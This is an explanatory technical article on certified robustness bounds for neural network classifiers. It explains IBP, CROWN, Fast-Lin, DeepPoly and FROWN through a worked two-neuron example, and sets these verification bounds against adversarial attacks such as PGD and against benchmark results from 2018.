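# Certified robustness bounds for neural networks: CROWN and its tightenings

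## What is a certified radius, and how does it differ from surviving an attack?

A robustness certificate for a neural network is a mathematical proof that no change to a given input, up to a stated size, alters the network's answer. That size is the certified radius. The subject grew out of a 2013 discovery by Christian Szegedy and colleagues that changes too small for a person to notice could make an accurate image classifier give the wrong label. An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example. Researchers have since written attacks, which search for adversarial examples, and verifiers, which try to prove that none exists within some distance of the original input.

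Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced the verifier CROWN in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, and later methods have tightened its bounds. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied the behaviour of one descendant, α,β-CROWN, in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* and still considered it state of the art in July 2026. These methods compute a lower bound on a distance that takes a few definitions to specify.

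### Margins and distances

A classifier takes a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, computes a score for each class, and outputs the class with the highest score. Most of the networks that verifiers handle are ReLU networks, which alternate weighted sums with a nonlinear function called the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). It leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative values with zero. Each such unit is a neuron, and its input z is its pre-activation.

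A margin is the score of the correct class minus the score of a rival class. With ten classes there are nine margins, and the network classifies the input correctly when all nine are positive. Ren and colleagues call a network locally robust if the smallest margin stays above zero at every input within distance ε of the original.

Distance is measured with a norm, and three are common. The ℓ∞ norm of a change is the largest change to any single coordinate, the ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. If every pixel in a 28 by 28 image, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, changes by 0.1, the change has size 0.1 in ℓ∞, 2.8 in ℓ2 and 78.4 in ℓ1, so a radius is meaningful only if its norm is stated. The set of all inputs within distance ε of the original is the ε-ball. In ℓ∞ this ball is a box, because each coordinate can change by up to ε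 independently of the others.

The minimum adversarial distortion, r*, is the size of the smallest change at which some margin falls to zero or below. It is the exact answer to the question of how far an input can safely move, and attacks and verifiers approach it from opposite sides:

certified radius ≤ r* ≤ size of any successful attack

Lyu, Ko and colleagues (2019) describe these upper and lower bounds in *Fastened CROWN* and note that the gap between them is usually not negligible. A failed attack supplies neither bound.

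### A network small enough to solve by hand

A network with one input and two neurons is enough to show all of this. Its margin is

g(x) = 0.3 + ReLU(x + 0.5) − 1.5·ReLU(x)

and the original input is x = 0, where g(0) = 0.3 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.8. With a single input the three norms coincide, and the ε-ball is the interval from −ε to ε.

The function has three straight pieces. To the right of zero, both neurons are on and g(x) = 0.8 − 0.5x. Between −0.5 and 0, only the first is on and g(x) = 0.8 + x. To the left of −0.5, both are off and g(x) = 0.3. The margin therefore reaches zero only at x = 1.6, so r* = 1.6.

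Now attack it. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) studied at length in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. In its ℓ∞ form, each step moves every coordinate by a fixed amount α in whichever direction raises the network's loss (a measure of its error), then projects the result back into the ε-ball:

next x = Π[ x + α·sgn(∇L(x)) ]

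Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss, sgn keeps only the sign of each entry, and Π is the projection. For the worked network, raising the loss means lowering g. To the right of zero, g slopes downward, so an attack that starts there keeps stepping right and reaches x = 1.6 if the ball is large enough. An attack that starts between −0.5 and 0 lowers g by stepping left, then stalls on the flat stretch, where g = 0.3 and the gradient is zero. A larger ball or more steps would not help. An attack that starts at exactly x = 0 also steps left in most software, which by convention sets the slope of ReLU at zero to 0 and so computes a slope of 1 for g.

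Someone who ran only that attack would report that the network survives perturbations of size 2, or even 200, although its true limit is 1.6.

### What a failed attack leaves open

The usual remedy is to restart from random points. In a ball of radius 2 around the worked input, half of all starting points lead to the adversarial region, so ten restarts would miss it about once in a thousand tries. But an image has hundreds or thousands of coordinates, and nobody knows in advance what fraction of starting points lead to an adversarial region. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) opens with an example where restarts failed. PGD ran for 200 steps with 10 random restarts on a picture of a handwritten eight, at ε = 0.1 in ℓ∞, and the network still classified the picture as an eight. An exhaustive search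 of the same ball found an image that the network classified as a two.

Mądry and colleagues had reason to be more optimistic about PGD. For several test images, they restarted it from 100,000 random points and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. But they acknowledged that isolated points with much higher loss might exist, and wrote that one can "never be certain" that an attack has found the most adversarial example.

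Flat stretches like the one in the worked network also occur in trained models. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports zero gradients during attacks on two classifiers trained on voting data, and traces them to the limits of floating-point arithmetic in models that had reached maximum confidence. Such a model looks robust because the attack has no gradient to follow. This is an example of gradient masking, in which the local gradient doesn't point usefully towards nearby adversarial examples.

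*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, by Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), shows how much measured robustness can depend on the attack. The defence combines predictions from several layers of a network at several noisy image resolutions. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a widely used battery of attacks at ε = 8/255 in ℓ∞ left it with 62% empirical robust accuracy, the share of test images still classified correctly after the attack. The evaluators then built perturbations against a copy of the model without the step that masked its gradients, averaging over the model's randomness. When they applied these perturbations to the original defence, its accuracy fell to 11%.

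Anyone can confirm a successful attack, however, by measuring the change to the input and running the network once on the result. This check is worth doing because an early version of that same evaluation had a bug that produced perturbations ten times larger than the limit. The evaluation now recommends saving the altered images and testing them with a separate script.

### Why nobody simply computes r*

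A proof that a ball contains no adversarial example has to cover infinitely many inputs, and producing one is computationally hard in general. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which introduced a verifier of the same name, proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that satisfies given linear constraints on its inputs and outputs. No efficient algorithm is known for any NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

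Their argument turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle, 3-SAT, asks whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies a list of clauses, each of which joins three variables or their negations with "or". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the expression

1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

equals 1 when at least one of the three terms is true and 0 when none is. Build one such unit for each of n clauses, add up the outputs, and the total reaches n exactly when some assignment satisfies every clause. A fast method for deciding whether the network's output can reach n would be a fast method for 3-SAT.

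Sälzer and Lange (2022) found gaps in the published proof and repaired them in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*. The result holds even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. Their repair also shows that the difficulty comes from the number of on-off patterns among the neurons, up to 2ⁿ for n neurons. Once the pattern is fixed, the whole network is a linear function and a linear program settles the question quickly. The hand calculation above could check every possible pattern because there were only three.

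Accepting an approximate radius does not remove this difficulty in general. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proves that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee an ℓ1 radius within a factor of about ln n of the true one, where n is the number of neurons. The difficulty also does not always depend on exact weight values. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows, under a standard assumption, that some networks stay hard to verify after a small random change to every weight. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves, also under a standard assumption, that going through a network's linear pieces one at a time is close to the best possible method in the worst case, even though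 the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

These statements all concern worst cases, and Soltanalian says that the theorem does not make typical trained networks hard. Katz and colleagues ran Reluplex on prototype networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with 5 inputs, 5 outputs and 300 ReLU neurons. It never had to explore anything like 2³⁰⁰ cases, but its running time rose steeply with the radius. At one test point, the proof took 6 seconds for an ℓ∞ radius of 0.01, 221 seconds for 0.025, 1,331 seconds for 0.05, and 14,560 seconds (about four hours) for 0.1. Networks for reading handwritten digits are larger, with hundreds of inputs and often thousands of neurons.

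### Settling for a lower bound

CROWN and its relatives compute a provable lower bound on r* rather than r* itself. For a chosen ε, they calculate a lower bound on each margin over the whole ball. If every bound is positive, the predicted class cannot change inside the ball. If any bound is negative, the result is inconclusive, because the bound may be loose and the true margin well above zero.

Such a verifier is sound, meaning it never declares a false property proved, but it is not complete, meaning it can't always decide a case with a proof or a counterexample, even given enough time. Reluplex is both sound and complete, at least in exact arithmetic. A radius is a certificate only if the method that computes it is sound, and some published radii don't meet this condition. CLEVER, a robustness score from several of the people who later built CROWN, estimates a safe radius by sampling gradients.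 *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) showed that flat or misleading gradients can push the score above the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation, so CLEVER, like a failed attack, can overstate robustness. Randomized smoothing, which adds noise to the input and takes a vote over many predictions, gives a certificate that holds with high probability. The CROWN family's certificates involve no sampling.

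A verifier that either proves robustness at a fixed ε or returns "unknown" can also be used to find a certified radius. Weng and colleagues do this by bisection. They enlarge the ball when the proof succeeds, shrink it when it fails, and stop when the largest ε that succeeded and the smallest that failed are close enough. This gives one radius per input, and papers in 2018 typically reported the average over a sample of test images.

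Most later work instead reports certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust at one fixed ε. A larger certified radius raises certified accuracy only if it brings an image up to that ε. At ε = 0.05, a better verifier that raises an image's certified radius from 0.02 to 0.04 leaves certified accuracy unchanged, while one that raises it from 0.049 to 0.051 adds the image to the certified share. Gowal and colleagues reported a verified error of 67.96% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, which is a certified accuracy of about 32%. When their exact solver timed out on an image, they used a relaxation that took less compute, and they counted the image as a failure if neither method settled it. The true share of robust images may therefore be higher than 32%, but not lower.

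Certified accuracy is thus a lower bound on the true share of robust inputs, and accuracy under attack is an upper bound. Terminology varies between papers. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) uses "empirical robust accuracy" for the share that a verifier proves robust, whereas the 62% and 11% above are shares that survived attacks.

### The cheapest bound

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the simplest way to get a sound lower bound. It passes a lowest and a highest possible value through the network for each neuron. Gowal and colleagues describe the step through a layer with weights W and biases b in terms of the midpoint μ and half-width r of each interval:

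new μ = Wμ + b, new r = |W|r

where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. ReLU never decreases, so applying it to the two ends of an interval gives the ends of the next one. The whole calculation costs about as much as running the network twice.

The pre-activation bounds, l and u, are the lower and upper limits on a neuron's input over the ball. Every method in the CROWN family needs them to determine which neurons are linear there. A neuron is linear if l ≥ 0, where it is always on and passes its input along unchanged, or if u ≤ 0, where it is always off and outputs zero. A neuron with l < 0 < u is unstable, and only unstable neurons force a verifier to approximate or to split into cases.

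In the worked network, the first neuron has pre-activation bounds 0.5 − ε and 0.5 + ε, so it stays on until ε passes 0.5. The second has bounds −ε and ε, so it is unstable in every ball. At ε = 0.3, the first neuron's output lies between 0.2 and 0.8 and the second's between 0 and 0.3. The lowest margin consistent with those ranges is 0.3 + 0.2 − 1.5 × 0.3 = 0.05, which is positive, so IBP certifies the ball. At ε = 0.4, the bound is 0.3 + 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.2, so IBP cannot certify the ball, although the true margin is at least 0.4 throughout it. For ε up to 0.5, the bound is 0.8 − 2.5ε, which reaches zero at ε = 0.32.

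IBP certifies a radius of 0.32, a fifth of the true radius of 1.6. The bound is loose because IBP minimizes the first neuron's output at x = −ε and maximizes the second's at x = +ε, although x can't take both values at once. An interval doesn't include information about which x produced which value. CROWN's backward linear bounds preserve that information by expressing the margin's lower bound as a function of x.

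## How does CROWN turn a network into a linear lower bound?

CROWN keeps the input x in the calculation by enclosing each unstable neuron between two straight lines and substituting those lines into the formula for the margin, layer by layer from the output back to the input. The result is one linear function of x that never exceeds the margin in the ε-ball. A short formula gives the minimum of a linear function over a ball, so the calculation needs no optimisation software.

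### Two lines around each neuron

Stable neurons are already linear and add no error. For an unstable ReLU neuron with pre-activation y, the graph bends at zero, between l and u. A line that joins the two ends of the graph, from (l, 0) to (u, u), lies on or above it:

ReLU(y) ≤ u(y − l)/(u − l)

Below the graph there is a choice. Any line through the origin with a slope a between 0 and 1 will do:

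ReLU(y) ≥ a·y, with 0 ≤ a ≤ 1

For positive y, a·y is at most y, and for negative y it is at most 0. The two lines form a linear relaxation of the neuron. The upper line is valid only while y stays between l and u, so a wrong pre-activation bound would invalidate the proof. This upper line is the tightest possible across the interval, but no single lower line is best everywhere. CROWN differs from the most closely related methods mainly in how it chooses a.

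### Substituting backwards

In the formula for the margin, each neuron's output is multiplied by a coefficient. To get a lower bound, CROWN must replace each of these terms with something no larger. It uses the neuron's lower line if the coefficient is positive and the upper line if it is negative, because multiplying by a negative number reverses an inequality.

The worked network had the margin g(x) = 0.3 + ReLU(x + 0.5) − 1.5·ReLU(x). At ε = 0.4 the first neuron is always on, so its output is x + 0.5. The second is unstable, with l = −0.4 and u = 0.4, and its coefficient is −1.5, so CROWN replaces its output with the upper line (x + 0.4)/2:

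g(x) ≥ 0.3 + (x + 0.5) − 1.5·(x + 0.4)/2 = 0.5 + 0.25x

The right-hand side is lowest at x = −0.4, where it equals 0.4. This is also the true minimum, so CROWN's bound is exact here, whereas IBP's bound on the same ball was −0.2. CROWN's bound is tighter because the first neuron contributes x and the second −0.75x, so most of the dependence on x cancels before CROWN minimizes over the ball.

In a deeper network the same step repeats. Let the row A hold the margin's coefficients on the outputs of some hidden layer, whose pre-activations are y = Wz + b, where z is the output of the layer before. CROWN multiplies each entry of A by the slope of the line it has selected for that neuron, which gives a new row A′. Substituting Wz + b for y then gives

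new coefficients on z = A′W, added constant = A′b + the intercepts of the upper lines, each times its coefficient in A

The lower line passes through the origin, so it adds nothing to the constant. The upper line crosses the vertical axis at −ul/(u − l), which is positive, and CROWN uses it only with a negative coefficient. Every neuron that uses the upper line therefore lowers the constant. CROWN chooses between the lines by the sign of the accumulated coefficient in A, which can differ from the sign of any single weight, so the same neuron may contribute its lower line to one margin and its upper line to another.

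When the substitution reaches the input, the margin is at least A·x + d for every x in the ball, where d collects all the constants. Zhang and colleagues give the minimum over an ℓp ball of radius ε around the original input x₀ in closed form:

A·x₀ + d − ε‖A‖q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

The last term is the most that a change of size ε can reduce the linear function. In an ℓ∞ ball, the adversary can move every coordinate by ε against the sign of its coefficient, so the reduction is ε times the sum of the absolute coefficients (their ℓ1 norm). In an ℓ1 ball, the adversary does best by putting the whole change on the coordinate whose coefficient is largest in absolute value. With A = (3, −4), the reduction is 7ε for an ℓ∞ ball, 5ε for an ℓ2 ball and 4ε for an ℓ1 ball.

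The argument also applies to functions other than a classifier's margin. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of bound to neural controllers, where the input is a range of physical states and the quantity that must stay positive expresses stability or safety.

### Every earlier layer needs its own bounds

The lines around a neuron depend on l and u, which CROWN computes one layer at a time. The first hidden layer's pre-activations are linear functions of the input, so the closed formula gives their exact limits. For the second layer, CROWN treats each neuron's pre-activation as if it were the network's output and runs a backward pass from it, once for the lower limit and once for the upper. It then does the same for the third layer, and so on until it reaches the margin.

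*An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) works through a network small enough to show what these passes gain. It has two inputs, p and q, each between −1 and 1. The first hidden layer computes ReLU(p + q) and ReLU(p − q). The second layer has a neuron s that applies ReLU to the sum of those two outputs, and a neuron t that applies it to their difference. The two class scores are s + t + 1 and t.

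The pre-activation of s has a true maximum of 2. IBP gives an upper bound of 4, because each of the two first-layer outputs lies between 0 and 2. A backward pass instead replaces the outputs with their upper lines, (p + q)/2 + 1 and (p − q)/2 + 1. Their sum is p + 2, because the q terms cancel, so the upper bound is 3.

Verifiers bound the margin as a single quantity because bounding each score separately can give a looser result. In the same network, the first score is at least 1 and the second is at most 2, which only proves that the margin is at least −1. Subtracting the scores first gives (s + t + 1) − t = s + 1, which is at least 1 because s is a ReLU output and so is never negative. In practice, a verifier merges the subtraction into the last layer's weights.

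Most of the computation goes into the passes for earlier layers. In a network with m layers of n neurons each, a backward pass from all n neurons of layer k multiplies n-by-n matrices about k times, and each multiplication takes on the order of n³ operations. The total over all layers is O(m²n³), so doubling the width multiplies the work by about eight, and doubling the depth multiplies it by about four. Running the network once on one input takes only about mn² multiplications. But CROWN's running time is polynomial, while that of exact methods such as Reluplex can grow exponentially.

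Current software avoids some of this work. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) describes a tool that first runs IBP through the whole network. Where IBP shows that a neuron is stable, its relaxation is already exact, so the tool runs backward passes only for unstable neurons and skips any layer that has none. It also offers a faster mode, CROWN-IBP, which keeps the IBP limits for all hidden layers and runs a single backward pass from the output. The final bounds are looser in this mode because the wider limits leave more neurons unstable and widen the gap between the two lines that bound each one.

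Because A and d depend on l and u, CROWN has no direct formula for the certified radius. A larger ε widens these pre-activation bounds and so changes A and d, which means A·x₀ + d − ε‖A‖q is not linear in ε. Finding the radius therefore takes bisection, and each step has to recompute the bounds for every layer. Weng and colleagues allowed up to 15 such steps per image for their earlier method, Fast-Lin. Stopping early may give a smaller radius than the method could certify, but the radius is still valid because every ε that passed the check has its own complete proof.

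### Choosing the lower line

CROWN selects a by area. Between l and u, the area between the lower line and the graph of ReLU is

½[a·l² + (1 − a)·u²]

This is a linear function of a, so its minimum is at one end of the range. If u ≥ |l|, meaning at least half of the neuron's input range is positive, the best slope by this measure is 1 and the lower bound is the line y. Otherwise the best slope is 0 and the lower bound is the line 0.

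Fast-Lin uses a different slope, a = u/(u − l), which makes the lower line parallel to the upper one. The coefficients then don't depend on which line the sign selects, so a neuron's upper and lower bounds share one row A and differ only in their constants. This saves time over CROWN, which generally needs two sets of coefficients. Zhang and colleagues present Fast-Lin as the special case of their framework in which the two slopes are equal.

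The worked network can tell the two rules apart once ε exceeds 0.5, because its first neuron then becomes unstable, with l = 0.5 − ε and u = 0.5 + ε. Since u is larger than |l|, CROWN sets a = 1 and keeps the line x + 0.5. The lower bound on the margin is

0.8 + 0.25x − 0.75ε

which has its minimum, 0.8 − ε, at x = −ε. CROWN therefore certifies a radius of 0.80, two and a half times IBP's radius and half the true one.

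Fast-Lin's slope for the first neuron is (0.5 + ε)/(2ε). With that line the lowest value, again at x = −ε while ε < 1, becomes

0.3 + (0.25 − ε²)/(2ε)

and this stays positive until ε reaches about 0.88. So Fast-Lin certifies a larger radius than CROWN on this network, even though its lower line encloses far more area. At ε = 0.85 the area between ReLU and the lower line is about 0.06 for CROWN and 0.24 for Fast-Lin. But area weighs every point of the interval equally, and the final bound depends on a single point, x = −0.85. There the first neuron's true output is 0. CROWN's line puts it at −0.35 and Fast-Lin's at −0.28, and that difference is enough to decide the case.

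Minimising area is thus a rule of thumb, applied to each neuron separately without accounting for where the worst input for the whole network lies. Later methods choose the slopes by optimising the final bound. The rule still did well on the trained networks of 2018, and CROWN's average radius was larger than Fast-Lin's on every ReLU network in Zhang and colleagues' large-network comparison.

### The same bound from two other directions

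Two other research groups reached nearly the same procedure by different routes. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, started from linear programming, which finds the smallest value of a linear function subject to linear inequalities. They required each unstable neuron's output to be at least 0, at least y, and no higher than the upper line. Minimising the margin subject to these inequalities gives a valid lower bound, but the program has a variable for every neuron, and solving it for every image and every rival class would take too long.

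Wong and Kolter instead used the dual, a companion problem that every linear program has. Any permitted solution of the dual, even a poor one, gives a valid lower bound on the minimum of the original. They showed that one backward pass through a slightly modified copy of the network finds such a solution. At each unstable neuron, the pass multiplies the incoming number by u/(u − l) if it has one sign and by a free parameter α between 0 and 1 if it has the other. This α is the slope a of CROWN's lower line. Wong and Kolter fixed it at u/(u − l), as Fast-Lin does, and Weng and colleagues noticed that the two methods compute layer bounds by the same procedure.

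Weng and colleagues also solved the linear program itself with a commercial solver, using Fast-Lin's limits for the hidden layers. On a three-layer network for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the solver certified an average ℓ∞ radius of 0.02428 and took 53 seconds per image. CROWN certified 0.02576 on the same images in about 1.4 seconds each. With the same hidden-layer limits, the solver's radius would have been at least as large as CROWN's, because the linear program uses both extreme lower lines at once. CROWN's larger radius must therefore come from its tighter limits for the hidden layers.

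Singh and colleagues came from program analysis, and their verifier, DeepPoly, uses abstract interpretation, which runs a program on whole sets of values instead of single ones. For each neuron, DeepPoly stores numerical limits l and u, one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound. Keeping both lower lines, 0 and y, would be more precise, but Singh and colleagues allowed only one because the number of constraints could otherwise grow rapidly in later layers. They chose the line that leaves the smaller area between the upper and lower lines, which is ½u(u − l) for slope 0 and ½(−l)(u − l) for slope 1. CROWN's rule makes the same choice.

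*Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) calls DeepPoly "mathematically identical to CROWN", and LeCates and Wu also treat the two as one analysis. But the published rules differ when u equals |l|, where DeepPoly uses slope 0 and CROWN uses slope 1. This choice can decide whether a proof succeeds, as it does in Singh and colleagues' own small network, where both first-layer neurons have limits of −2 and 2. With slope 0, the pre-activation of s is at least 0 and the margin at least 1, which proves the property. With slope 1, the lower bound on that pre-activation is (p + q) + (p − q) = 2p, which can fall to −2. The neuron s then appears unstable, with limits of −2 and 3, so CROWN uses slope 1 again, and the margin's lower bound is 2p + 1, or −1 at worst. The proof fails because a line of slope 1 allows negative outputs that a ReLU never produces. Exact ties should be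 rare among trained weights, which are long decimals.

DeepPoly also handled convolutional networks, which Fast-Lin's original implementation did not, and accounted for floating-point rounding errors. Singh and colleagues used it to prove robustness to small image rotations by splitting the range of angles into pieces and verifying each piece. *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025) describes DeepPoly as one of the most widely used certifiers based on abstract interpretation.

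### Curved activation functions

The backward pass works with any activation function that can be bounded between l and u by one line above and one line below. The CROWN paper's title therefore refers to "general activation functions". This generality was CROWN's main advance in scope over Fast-Lin and the Wong–Kolter dual, which covered only ReLU networks.

The functions tanh and sigmoid are both S-shaped. They curve upwards (are convex) for negative y and downwards (are concave) for positive y. Where a curve is concave, a chord between two of its points lies below it and any tangent lies above it. Where it is convex, the two swap places. Zhang and colleagues therefore distinguish these cases:

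- If l ≥ 0, the lower line is the chord between the ends of the interval, and the upper line is a tangent at any point between them.
- If u ≤ 0, the lower line is a tangent and the upper line is the chord.
- If l < 0 < u, the upper line starts at the left end of the curve and touches it at some point d ≥ 0. The lower line starts at the right end and touches the curve at some d ≤ 0. If the point of contact would fall outside the interval, the chord replaces the tangent.

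For tanh between −1 and 1, the upper line starts at (−1, −0.76) and touches the curve near y = 0.46. At y = 1 the line reaches 0.87, above tanh(1) = 0.76. No formula gives the point of contact, so CROWN finds it by binary search. Arctan has the same shape and follows the same rules, and users can add other functions by supplying a suitable pair of lines.

A curved activation function leaves some error at every neuron whose input can vary, whereas the stable neurons in a ReLU network add none. Curved functions take only modestly more computing time. On six-layer CIFAR-10 networks with more than 10,000 neurons, CROWN took about 49 seconds per image for ReLU and 60 for tanh in ℓ∞, on a single processor thread. The average certified radius was 0.00114 for the ReLU network and 0.00055 for the tanh network. The networks were trained separately, so the smaller radius may reflect a less robust network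 as well as a looser bound.

Zhang and colleagues also tried parabolas in place of lines. A parabola can follow a bend more closely, but it makes the bound a quadratic function, which can be hard to minimize over a ball. To keep the problem convex, so that any local minimum is the global one, they used upward-curving parabolas as lower bounds and straight lines as upper bounds. Gradient descent then found the minimum, usually within a few steps. It has to converge, because stopping early would give a number above the true minimum, which is not a valid lower bound. For a network with one hidden layer, the quadratic depends directly on the input. In deeper networks it depends on the outputs of an earlier hidden layer, and the method must use numerical limits on those outputs. The quadratic version gave some of the largest bounds on small two-layer networks, but Zhang and colleagues' results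 for large networks use the linear one.

### How large were the certified radii in 2018?

To compare CROWN with Fast-Lin, Zhang and colleagues used the same trained networks, 100 test images and randomly chosen target classes as Weng and colleagues. For four of the networks, each with 1,024 neurons per hidden layer, the table gives the average ℓ∞ radii and the average size of the smallest adversarial change that an attack found.

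| Network | Fast-Lin | CROWN | Attack | Attack ÷ CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers | 0.03083 | 0.03353 | 0.1291 | 3.9 |
| MNIST, 3 layers | 0.02216 | 0.02576 | 0.1484 | 5.8 |
| MNIST, 4 layers | 0.00823 | 0.00997 | 0.1303 | 13.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers | 0.00134 | 0.00169 | 0.0218 | 12.9 |

CROWN's improvement over Fast-Lin grew with depth on the MNIST networks, from 9% with two layers to 21% with four, and was 26% on the CIFAR-10 network. CROWN also took longer to compute. The average time per image rose from 8.98 to 16.66 seconds on the CIFAR-10 network and from 1.53 to 3.57 seconds, a factor of 2.3, on the four-layer MNIST network. Zhang and colleagues summarise the increase as less than a factor of two, which is correct for the CIFAR-10 network but not for the four-layer MNIST network.

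Each of these radii guarantees only that the network will not switch to one randomly chosen wrong class. A radius that rules out a switch to any wrong class is smaller. When the target was the runner-up, the class with the second-highest score, CROWN's average radius fell from 0.00997 to 0.00861 on the four-layer MNIST network and from 0.00169 to 0.00148 on the CIFAR-10 network. Weng and colleagues also measured Fast-Lin against all nine wrong classes at once on the three-layer MNIST network, and its average radius fell from 0.02216 to 0.01808.

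These radii are easier to interpret in grey levels, the whole numbers from 0 to 255 that an ordinary image file uses to store brightness. If the network's inputs span a range of width 1, as is usual, one level is about 0.0039. On the four-layer MNIST network, CROWN raised the average radius from 2.1 levels to 2.5. Stored images can only change by whole levels, so both radii cover changes of up to two levels at every pixel, and for a typical stored image the improvement would not rule out any new adversarial images. On the CIFAR-10 network, the average rose from 0.34 levels to 0.43. Two different image files must differ by at least one level somewhere, so a ball of radius 0.43 levels contains no stored image except the original.

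The attacks needed average changes of about 33 levels on the four-layer MNIST network and 5.6 on the CIFAR-10 one. Both figures are about thirteen times CROWN's certified radius, and the minimum adversarial distortion lies between the two. Much of this gap seems to come from looseness in the bound, since going from two layers to four on MNIST hardly changed the size of the attacks but cut CROWN's radius by more than two-thirds.

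The exact minimum distortion can be computed only for much smaller networks. Weng and colleagues used Reluplex to compute it for MNIST networks with 20 neurons per hidden layer. With three layers, the true minimum averaged 0.068. The best attack found changes averaging 0.081, about a fifth too large, while Fast-Lin certified 0.023, about a third of the true value. Reluplex took an average of 11.6 hours per image, and Fast-Lin took six milliseconds.

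## How much is gained by optimising the relaxing lines?

CROWN uses an area-based rule to set the slope of each neuron's lower line separately, before it computes anything about the margin. Two later methods, FROWN and α-CROWN, search for the lines that give the highest final bound. This search nearly doubles the certified radius on some networks but barely changes it on others.

### The best slope in the worked network

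The worked network has the margin g(x) = 0.3 + ReLU(x + 0.5) − 1.5·ReLU(x) and a true radius of 1.6. Once ε passes 0.5, both neurons are unstable. The second has a negative coefficient, so CROWN replaces it with its upper line, which leaves nothing to choose. The only free number is a, the slope of the first neuron's lower line. Substituting both lines gives

g(x) ≥ 0.3 + 0.5a − 0.75ε + (a − 0.75)x

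and the lowest value of the right-hand side over the ball is

0.3 + 0.5a − 0.75ε − |a − 0.75|ε

As a function of a, this bound rises linearly to a maximum at a = 0.75, then falls linearly, whatever the value of ε. At the maximum, x cancels and the bound is 0.675 − 0.75ε, which is positive for ε below 0.90. CROWN's area rule sets a = 1 and certifies a radius of 0.80, while Fast-Lin's parallel line certifies about 0.88. The best slope therefore gives a radius one eighth larger than CROWN's, but only 56% of the true radius.

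The second neuron's upper line prevents any further improvement. At ε = 0.9 and x = −0.5, that line has a height of 0.2, although the neuron outputs zero. This error loosens the bound by 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3, which equals the true margin at that point, and no choice of a affects it.

### When a linear program cannot improve on CROWN

Another way to look for a better bound is to give CROWN's lines to a linear programming solver. Lyu and colleagues proved that CROWN's closed-form bound is already the exact solution of the linear program under two conditions, so the solver cannot improve it. Each neuron must have exactly one upper and one lower line, and every bound in the network, including the limits for hidden neurons, must use the same lines. They call the second condition self-consistency.

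The backward pass shows why. The margin is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs, and the program allows each output to lie anywhere between its two lines. The margin is smallest when outputs with positive coefficients lie on their lower lines and outputs with negative coefficients lie on their upper lines, which are the lines CROWN uses. These choices can't conflict, because for given inputs no constraint ties one neuron's output to another's. The same reasoning applies to each earlier layer. The program also requires every pre-activation to stay between l and u, a constraint that CROWN's substitution ignores. Under self-consistency this constraint is redundant, because the same lines produced those limits.

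Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026) state in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* that, under mild conditions, the same equivalence holds for the backward passes in current verifiers. They also note that the backward pass is far more efficient than a standard solver.

A method must therefore violate one of the two conditions to get a better bound. The solver that Weng and colleagues ran on Fast-Lin's limits violated the first by using both extreme lower lines of each ReLU at once. Lyu and colleagues' method, FROWN (Fastened CROWN), violates the second.

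### Different lines for different bounds

Suppose the network in the worked example had a second rival class, with margin 0.1 + ReLU(x + 0.5). This margin never falls below 0.1. At ε = 0.85, a lower line with slope a gives it a bound of 0.1 − 0.35a, which is positive only if a is below about 0.29. The original margin g has a positive bound on the same ball only if a lies between about 0.72 and 0.86. No single slope certifies both margins, but slope 0 certifies the new margin and slope 0.75 certifies g. The two proofs can be used together because both lines lie below the ReLU.

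The same conflict arises in hidden layers. Each neuron's lower limit requires a separate minimisation and its upper limit a separate maximisation, and the lines that suit one of these problems may be poor for another.

Under self-consistency, a line closer to the activation function over the whole interval can never make the final bound worse. Lyu and colleagues point out that this guarantee is lost when the bounds use separate lines. A line only has to be valid between l and u. If one set of earlier lines produced those limits and the current pass uses another set, the substituted expression for the pre-activation can fall outside them.

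Suppose a ReLU's input has proven limits of −1 and 1, but the current pass allows it to reach 1.4. The usual upper line, (y + 1)/2, gives 1.2 there. A flat line at height 1 gives the better value, 1, even though it is looser everywhere on [−1, 1] except at the right-hand end. Both lines are sound because the network's actual pre-activation never leaves that interval. The best line for a neuron therefore depends on more than that neuron, so FROWN has to search using the bound itself.

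### Why the search is hard, and how FROWN simplifies it

With one hidden layer, the best slopes are easy to find because the final bound is a concave function of the slopes, so any local maximum is also global. The coefficients and constant in the bound are linear in the slopes, and subtracting a norm of the coefficients keeps the bound concave. The tent above is the simplest case.

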